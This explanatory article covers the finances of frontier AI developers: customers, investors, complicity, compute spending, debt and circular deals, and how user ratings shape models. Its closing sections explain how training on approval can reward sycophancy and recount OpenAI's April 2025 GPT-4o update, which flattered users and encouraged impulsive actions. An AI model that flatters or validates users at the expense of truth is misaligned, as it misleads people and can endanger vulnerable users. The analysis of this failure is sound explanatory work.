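# The responsibility of AI users and investors, and how market demand shapes AI companies' decisions

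## Who pays for AI, and what complicity means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on customers who pay to use their models and on investors and lenders who fund the next ones. A much larger group of people use the models for free. Critics of the industry argue that everyone in these groups helps to sustain it and so shares responsibility for the harm it does. Others think that using or funding AI is harmless, or even good. The dispute is partly about how the money moves and partly about the old philosophical question of when one person is responsible for what another does.

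Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### What the developers sell, and to whom

A frontier developer can sell the use of a trained model for a monthly fee, by the amount of use, or through a contract with a whole organisation. It can also give the use away and charge advertisers. OpenAI does all of these. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage-based APIs and advertising. An API, or application programming interface, lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers, so a traveller who types a question into an airline's help window may be using a frontier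 model without knowing whose it is.

OpenAI added these lines of business one at a time. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that ChatGPT began as a research preview and that OpenAI added subscriptions as people wanted more capability and reliability. Workplace plans and pricing by use followed, and more recently advertising. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, gave a different reason for the first subscriptions in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). He said that computing power was short and a paywall kept the service usable, and that "we weren't even trying to make money."

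Most users still pay nothing. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users, in its March funding announcement, *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*. In the United States, only about 3% of households were paying for any AI service in February 2026, according to figures cited by Michigan Public from the Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's customer transactions.

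Free users still benefit OpenAI, which shows them advertisements and cites their number to investors. The advertisers are also customers, and there were more than 100,000 by October 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI has promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. One subscriber who spoke to Michigan Public was unconvinced and does product research on a paid service without advertising.

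Many other people use AI because an employer or a university bought it for them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reports more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT. An employer picks the supplier and signs the contract, so the employees whose use generates the bill may have had no say in the choice.

Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of their contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Businesses provided a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March, so households account for a much smaller share of revenue at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

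Governments also buy AI and can be demanding customers. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and warned that it could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

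### Who supplies the capital

Capital is money provided in exchange for part-ownership (equity) or a promise of repayment (debt). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) identified nearly $100 billion of debt and equity raised across all frontier developers by September 2025. OpenAI raised more than that in a single round in March 2026.

OpenAI's funding round drew many kinds of investors. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored it, and Microsoft added to its earlier investment. Venture capital firms, which pool money from wealthy investors and institutions to buy stakes in young companies, also took part, as did large asset managers and the University of California's investment office. Individuals invested over $3 billion through their banks. A group of banks also gave OpenAI a credit line, which it had not yet used. OpenAI runs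 its models on Nvidia's chips and rents computing from Amazon and Microsoft, so part of what these three companies invest can return to them as payment.

The general public can now invest directly in Anthropic. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

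Whether a share buyer's money reaches the company depends on who is selling. In the primary market, the company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. In the secondary market, one investor buys from another and the company receives nothing. Anthropic's offering included both kinds of sale, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company gets no money from the shares that existing holders sell. Nearly everyone who has bought shares since the offering has bought them from another investor. Anthropic also has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its strategic business partners.

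The largest group of owners of AI companies may be people who never chose to invest in them. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the 500 large American companies of the S&P 500, and since 2024 Americans have held more money in such funds than in funds whose managers pick shares. *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* (Choe, 2026) describes the effect on workers with a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account: when a company enters the index, the fund buys its shares, whatever the saver thinks of the company. Nasdaq has changed its rules so that very large newly listed companies can join its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Anthropic will join on 21 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

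### Responsibility, blame and complicity

Suppose a thief steals bicycles and sells them on Saturdays from the back of a van. One customer knows where the bicycles come from and buys one anyway, because it is cheap. Four notions help to sort out who answers for what:

- **Causal responsibility** means only that someone's conduct helped to bring an outcome about. An owner who forgot to lock a bicycle is among the causes of its loss.
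- **Moral responsibility** means that others can fairly ask the person to justify the conduct, because the person acted freely enough and knew enough.
- **Blame** is the further judgement that the person did wrong and has no adequate excuse.
- **Complicity** is responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits.

The principal wrongdoer is the person who commits the wrong, such as a thief. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to another person's wrong. On their account, people who commit a wrong together are joint principals, and each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, are not complicit. Gardner likewise argues in *Complicity and causality* that accomplices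 and principals both contribute causally, but in different ways. Other philosophers think that taking part in a collective wrong can be enough for complicity even if one person's part changes nothing, which matters for a subscriber who is one of fifty million.

Buying the stolen bicycle cannot have caused its theft, which had already happened, but it rewards the thief and gives the thief reason to expect a buyer next Saturday. If the customer comes every week, the thief may steal with that customer in mind. Similarly, a subscription to an AI service cannot have caused the model that the subscriber is already using, so any contribution must be to what the company does next. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in instalments against "real demand signals". A demand signal is anything customers or investors do from which a company can learn what people will pay for.

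A charge of complicity, then, has to establish a principal wrong, a contribution to it or participation in it, and some knowledge of both. *What is complicity?*, a summary of Lepora and Goodin's conditions, treats knowledge as two requirements: the person must know of the contribution and know that the thing contributed to is wrong. (Some philosophers ask for less, and count even unwitting participation in an unjust system.) Applied to the van, the conditions give these results:

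| Person | Contributes? | Knows? | Acts freely? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer who knows the bicycles are stolen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complicit and open to blame |
| Customer who sees a convincing forged receipt | Yes | No | Yes | Not complicit |
| Mechanic who repaints the frames because the thief threatens violence | Yes | Yes | No | Complicit, not to blame |
| Neighbour who learns of the thefts years later and forgives them | No | Yes | Yes | Not complicit |
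| Second thief who helps to cut the locks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joint principal |

The mechanic's case shows why complicity and blame need separate names. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, which uses a coerced bank teller to make the same point, sets out the relation as a formula:

blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness here means how bad the principal wrong is. Responsibility depends on how voluntary the act was and on the two kinds of knowledge. The teller had no choice, so responsibility is zero, both products are zero, and the teller bears no blame. A customer who only wants a cheap bicycle, and would be glad to see the thief find honest work, has no shared purpose, so the second product is zero and only the first remains. Hardly any AI user wants the harms that critics complain of, so users' blame depends almost entirely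 on the first product, which can be very small if their contribution is very small.

Nobody can put real numbers into such a formula. The test of contribution also has to come before it, because the second product would otherwise assign blame to a person who shares the thief's aims but does nothing.

Mellema (2016) uses the word more strictly in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, arguing that an accomplice must perform a contributing act and that performing one is always blameworthy. On this view, a mechanic could not be complicit but blameless. The looser usage seems more helpful for AI because the people who sustain the companies differ so much in how freely they act and how much they know. An employee who must use the firm's chatbot has limited choice. Someone saving for retirement may not know that their fund holds AI shares. A venture capitalist who spent weeks studying the company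 before investing has neither excuse and has contributed far more money.

What investors know depends partly on what companies tell them. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or something comparable, only briefly and plays it down. If that is right, an investor who relied on the prospectus alone would know less about the gravest alleged harm than someone who follows the public debate.

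### The alleged wrongs

Critics of frontier AI developers say that chatbots can harm vulnerable users, for example by encouraging a child or a person in a mental-health crisis to do something dangerous. They object to armed forces and security agencies using models to select targets or watch populations. They also expect AI to put people out of work, and they object to the electricity and water that data centres use. Some fear a catastrophe in which a future system escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

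The principal wrongdoer differs from case to case. If a company carelessly releases a chatbot that injures its users, the company itself commits the wrong, and a paying customer is one step away. If an army misuses a model, the army is the principal and the developer is at most an accomplice, so the customer is two steps away, which Mellema calls indirect complicity. An employer who replaces staff with software harms them, but many people would deny that the employer wrongs them, and without a wrong there is nothing to be complicit in. The catastrophe has not happened, so anyone who accuses a developer over it today has to argue that exposing other people to the risk is already a wrong.

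People disagree about whether developing AI is wrong at all. OpenAI argues that releasing useful systems early is the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI, and it credits the technology with faster scientific discovery and higher productivity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. If accounts like these are right, there is no wrongdoing for a ChatGPT subscriber or an Anthropic shareholder to be complicit in.

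A person can also accept that developing AI is permissible and still condemn a particular decision, such as releasing a product to teenagers without adequate testing. Anyone who accuses customers and investors of complicity in that decision then has to show that their money or use contributed to it. Even a sound accusation may not settle what the customers and investors should do. For example, an aid agency that feeds a starving region may also have to supply the local warlord, and that complicity does not prove that the agency should have stayed away.

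## How spending and investment become more powerful AI

When a customer pays a frontier developer, some of the money goes to inference, running a finished model to answer that customer's requests. The developer can spend the rest on research compute, the computing power it uses to run experiments and train new models. Better models attract more customers, who bring in more money. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop, in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI." Investors add further capital, often because they expect the developer to attract more customers.

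### What research compute buys

AI companies seem to use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. OpenAI used the rest to test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that it never released. The share for final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings show their research spending. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error, but extra money seems to pay mainly for trying more ideas.

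Somebody also has to think of the ideas and write the code that tests them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple equation for how the two inputs combine:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same researchers, doubling the research compute multiplies the speed by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Doubling both compute and labour doubles the speed. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

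Labour here includes work done by AI, which gives a developer a second loop that doesn't involve customers. A better model does more of the research on its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks this is too high, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, money explains more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the second loop, AI building AI, the core of its business plan, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals.

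Better models most clearly raise revenue when they cross some threshold of usefulness. GPT-3, OpenAI's model before ChatGPT, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and the GPT-4 model raised OpenAI's revenue to $1 billion a year in 2023. You and Bye see a similar jump around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when AI agents became good enough at programming for businesses to buy far more of them. But revenue also grows because people slowly learn to use existing models. You and Bye expect that it would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, so rising sales in a given year don't prove that research improved that year.

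### Who paid Anthropic's bills in 2025

Epoch AI has estimated Anthropic's accounts for 2025 from reporting by The Information, a technology news site:

| Anthropic in 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue from customers | 4.5 |
| Inference | 2.7 |
| Left after inference | 1.8 |
| Research compute | 4.1 |
| Staff and other costs | 2.9 |
| Total spending | 9.7 |
| Spending not covered by revenue | 5.2 |

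Customers paid Anthropic $4.5 billion, and serving them cost $2.7 billion. That left $1.8 billion, a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40%. Spending all $1.8 billion on research compute would have covered 44% of the research compute bill and left nothing for salaries. The company's total spending exceeded its revenue by $5.2 billion, which investors covered, so for every dollar it spent from customers, it spent about $1.16 from investors.

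These numbers are rough. They rest partly on projections that Anthropic labelled optimistic near the end of the year, and Epoch calls its own estimates somewhat speculative. Revenue also fell short of costs at OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, figures that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. By these figures, revenue covered 38% of OpenAI's costs, compared with 46% of Anthropic's.

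A company can make a loss of this kind even when its product is profitable. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model, and the next year the model brings in $2 billion more than it costs to run. The model has earned back twice its training cost. But if the developer spends $4 billion that year on training the successor, it reports a $2 billion loss. The developer could avoid the loss by not increasing its research spending, but it might then lose customers to rivals whose models keep improving. Investors in such a company are mostly paying for each generation of models to be bigger than the last.

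### How the balance shifted in 2026

Customers' payments then grew rapidly. According to You and Bye, the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (a recent period's revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of the August total and OpenAI for a little over $40 billion.

Comparing the two companies' revenue makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is, because they count sales through cloud platforms differently. Suppose a business spends $100 on a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic would book the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would book only the $80 it receives. In both cases, the customer has paid $100 and the developer has $80 to spend.

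This growth raised Anthropic's revenue above its spending on compute, according to its prospectus. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 for every dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million. Much of the new revenue came from large customers. The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September.

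Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion. The company blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. Revenue still covered 97% of operating expenses.

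Anthropic's official net result looks far worse, with a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it owed to noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. That loss involved no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over the same six months.

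Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its research, unlike in 2025. The company still needs investors to grow faster than its revenue allows.

### How investors amplify demand

An investor who buys part of a company is buying a claim on all the cash that it will produce in future. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because the investor has to wait for it and may never get it. The discount rate is the yearly return that the investor demands for waiting and taking the risk. If a company will produce cash flow C next year, and this amount will then grow at a constant rate g for ever, its value at discount rate r is the sum

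C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

which simplifies to

value = C / (r − g)

Take a company that will produce $10 billion next year, and investors who demand a 10% return. The only thing that changes in this table is how fast they expect the cash flow to grow:

| Expected growth | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | $167 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion |
| 6% | $250 billion |
| 7% | $333 billion |
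| 8% | $500 billion |

Raising expected growth from 5% to 6% adds $50 billion to the value, though next year's cash flow is the same. The closer expected growth comes to the discount rate, the more each further percentage point adds. The formula works only if growth stays below the discount rate, so analysts can't apply it directly to a company whose sales are doubling or tripling. They forecast the fast years one by one and use the formula for the slower years afterwards. The value still depends heavily on growth that has not happened yet.

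Investors have very high expectations for Anthropic. Those who funded the company in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, when its run-rate revenue was $47 billion. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, calculated that such a price made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, seven to ten times the May 2026 run rate, with gross margins of 40% to 50%.

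A customer's payment therefore gives the company income and also signals demand, which helps investors judge how fast that income will grow. If they raise their estimate, the company can sell the same fraction of itself for more money. In December 2025, investors' valuation of Anthropic was $183 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Eleven months later, the price of its stock-market offering implied a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

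That offering grew after the first day because the banks running it used their option to buy more shares. It totaled 1,127 million shares when Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November. The company received $91.6 billion of the proceeds and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Together the sales raised $117.6 billion for roughly 8% of the company, compared with about $14 billion for the same share at the previous December's valuation. Anthropic raised this money in a few days, and it was about three and a half times the $33.2 billion that customers had paid the company in the first nine months of the year.

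Amplification also works downwards, and it depends more on how results compare with expectations than on the results themselves. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4% on the news that it had grown by about 45% in the third quarter, which would be fast for almost any company but was less than expected. The drop would probably have been larger if investors had not already known that the company was having a difficult summer. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 4% is $60 billion, more than three times what customers paid Anthropic in that quarter.

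Investors do not reward every kind of expansion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that by April 2026 demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because the company was spending so heavily on compute, while Anthropic had won credit for restraint. Investors were asking whether customers would ever pay for all that capacity, and their answer affects how much a developer can afford to order.

### Why developers order compute years ahead

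A data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Before it can open, someone has to find a site with a large enough power connection, get permits, put up the buildings and order the chips, so an AI developer has to guess demand in advance. If it waited until customers were queuing, it would have no computers to serve them or to develop its next model.

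A developer that overestimates demand and orders too much computing capacity pays for idle machines. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly, which many took as a reference to OpenAI. A developer that orders too little has to turn customers away, slow its research or rent whatever it can find. The newsletter writer taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would suffer for it.

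Anthropic's third-quarter accounts support that view. According to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the $5.0 billion of compute the company bought at short notice cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had rented an entire data centre from a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Without the short-notice capacity, though, it would have missed some of the quarter's revenue, so its mistake was ordering the compute late rather than buying it.

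Anthropic has responded by ordering much more. Its purchase commitments and leases now total about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI's commitments are similar in size. Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, put them at $750 billion in September.

Some of these commitments are easier to exit than others. A contract between Anthropic and SpaceX, the Musk company that owns xAI, is worth $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. However, Tully examined $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts and found that the company must pay about 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

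Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less. In June 2026 they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reports, although the company has been offering discounts to those who sign long contracts. At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. The $117.6 billion from its share sales brings the total to about $264 billion, less than a third of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from future customers and investors. Anthropic states in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

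Once the company has signed these commitments, it therefore needs strong sales to pay for the expansion it has already ordered, whereas before signing it could treat them as an opportunity to expand.

### What debt and circular deals add

Developers can also build with borrowed money, even before they have much revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

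The largest piece, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. It works like this:

1. A company set up for this one purpose borrows the money from investment funds and banks.
2. It buys the chips in about sixteen batches and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which benefits commercially when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

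Broadcom lends no money itself, but its support reassures lenders because it has a longer record and steadier income than Anthropic. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest slice of debt with Broadcom's support, $24 billion, and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. On $24 billion, that difference of 2.75 percentage points would come to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference, since the supported lenders also get their money back first.

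The rest of the debt, about $15.2 billion, funds buildings at five sites. The sites' developers will rent the buildings to Fluidstack, which will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer of one of the sites.

Debt lets companies buy chips and construct buildings now, based on a guess about future customers. A wrong guess is riskier with borrowed money than with shareholders' money. In a bad year, shareholders bear the loss through a lower share price, but the company still owes its lenders the same payments.

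Broadcom and Google are helping their own customer buy from them, and many suppliers go further and invest in the customer directly. People call these arrangements circular deals. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, and the developer spends that money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and has its cash back, minus the cost of making the chips. The developer has in effect paid with shares. Both companies may look more successful, even though nobody else has bought anything.

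Frontier developers commonly buy from their own investors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute. They have also invested in it, buy its models and compete with it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In November, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares, a class held mainly by its strategic partners.

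The case against circular deals is that they make demand harder to judge and concentrate risk. A chipmaker's rising sales may look like growing public demand for AI when the chipmaker has supplied some of the money itself. If a customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales to that customer and its investment.

However, deals in which a supplier takes shares instead of cash can reasonably be defended. The supplier is betting that customers will come, as any other investor does, and it may understand the business better than most. The chips are real, and researchers can use them. If customers do come, the deal will merely have provided the compute sooner. A loop with few outside customers would be worrying, but Anthropic's does not look like that, because the thousands of customers now paying it more than $100,000 a year include businesses outside the loop.

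### Where the loop could break

Demand could grow more slowly than costs. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and competitors were cutting prices too. Growth may have slowed more sharply towards the end of the summer. You and Bye give a run-rate of $65 billion for the end of July, and revenue for the whole quarter works out at $68 billion a year, which leaves little growth for August and September. The July figure comes from a press report, so this comparison is only suggestive.

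Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the models. People disliked several of Anthropic's releases, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed them. If he is right, some demand moved from Anthropic to a competitor, so the loop slowed at one company and sped up at the other. A fall in demand for AI as a whole would be different, because the developers' fixed payments would all come due at the same time.

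Borrowing could also become more expensive. Lenders already charge 7.75% on the $3.2 billion of debt for one of the five data-centre sites built for Anthropic, even though Google has promised to back the debt. Epoch AI reads the rate as a sign that lenders see meaningful risks, probably including construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

Higher interest rates would make new debt more expensive for developers and lead investors to demand a higher return on shares. For the company in the table with 5% expected growth, raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% cuts its value from $200 billion to $167 billion, so selling the same number of shares would raise a sixth less.

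Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence for this is good but limited. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion against revenue that had yet to appear, but they lent only 13% of the chip money without Broadcom's backing, and the loans have not been through a downturn. If Broadcom and Google became less willing to back their customers, or if lenders began to doubt Broadcom and Google, the next $50 billion would be harder to raise.

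The third limit is physical, because companies can only buy as many chips as are made. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of the demand for compute. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year.

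For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long that could last, assuming the two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world's investment in AI would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the entire economy.

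A break at any of these points would slow AI development without removing the AI that already exists. Developers could keep selling their current models, probably at a profit if they cut their research. Chips would keep getting better, and researchers with a fixed amount of compute could still train new models. Falling demand would therefore not stop AI development altogether, contrary to what some people hope and others fear. A slower pace could still matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research or regulation needs more time.

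### Developers inside Google and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI and on persuading investors that they will sell more. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that earn most of their money from other things, chiefly advertising, and can spend those profits on research compute. In principle, Google could keep funding DeepMind even if hardly anyone subscribed to Gemini for several years.

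Google also owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, while Meta owned about a tenth. Not all of this reaches their frontier researchers. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and both companies use large amounts to choose which advertisements, posts or videos to show people. Epoch estimates that DeepMind may have had computing power equivalent to anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, so DeepMind may not have had more compute than OpenAI, despite Google's wealth.

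Older businesses also have limits. Epoch's figures show the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In June, Google was already planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Even the richest developer now has to care what investors think of AI, though it has much longer to justify their confidence.

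A customer's choice of model also affects these companies less than one might expect. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, so a business that switches from Gemini to Claude may still send part of its money to Google.

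## How users' choices and ratings shape the products

Demand affects what developers build as well as how much they can spend on it. Even people who have never paid for ChatGPT can influence it by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, because OpenAI has used those ratings in training. Developers also learn from what people choose, how often they return and when they leave:

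| Signal | What a developer can learn | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked an answer | Whether the answer was true, or turned out well |
| Choice between two answers | Which one someone prefers | Whether either is any good |
| Time spent and return visits | Whether the product holds people's attention | Whether they are glad that it does |
| Cancellation | That a customer has left | Why, unless the customer explains |
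| Requests from businesses | What the buyer needs | What the employees who use the product think |

These signals also help OpenAI decide whether to release a new version. In an A/B test, the company gives the version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. Cancellations come after the release.

Businesses often want things that individuals don't. A company that has built its work around one model needs that model to keep behaving the same way. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can keep using some older models for a limited period while they adapt. In 2025, individual subscribers who wanted an old model back had to protest.

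### How training on approval can reward flattery

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes some kinds of response more likely and others less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process, which runs roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt, and the model produces several responses.
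2. The developer scores each response using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
3. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.
4. After many rounds, whatever the high-scoring responses have in common becomes more frequent, including features that nobody meant to reward.

If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic responses as ones that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without being better.

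A made-up example shows how much depends on the weight given to approval. Someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If w is the weight on approval, then

total score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
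| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight passes about 43%. Users' tastes are the same in every row, and the developer may never have intended to reward flattery. The risk is probably greatest in personal advice, where quality is hard to score because there is no answer key.

Developers would also lose useful information if they left out users' ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and developers cannot foresee every way an answer might fail.

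### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental-health problems or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made things worse. That assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

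Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, yet none of the pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

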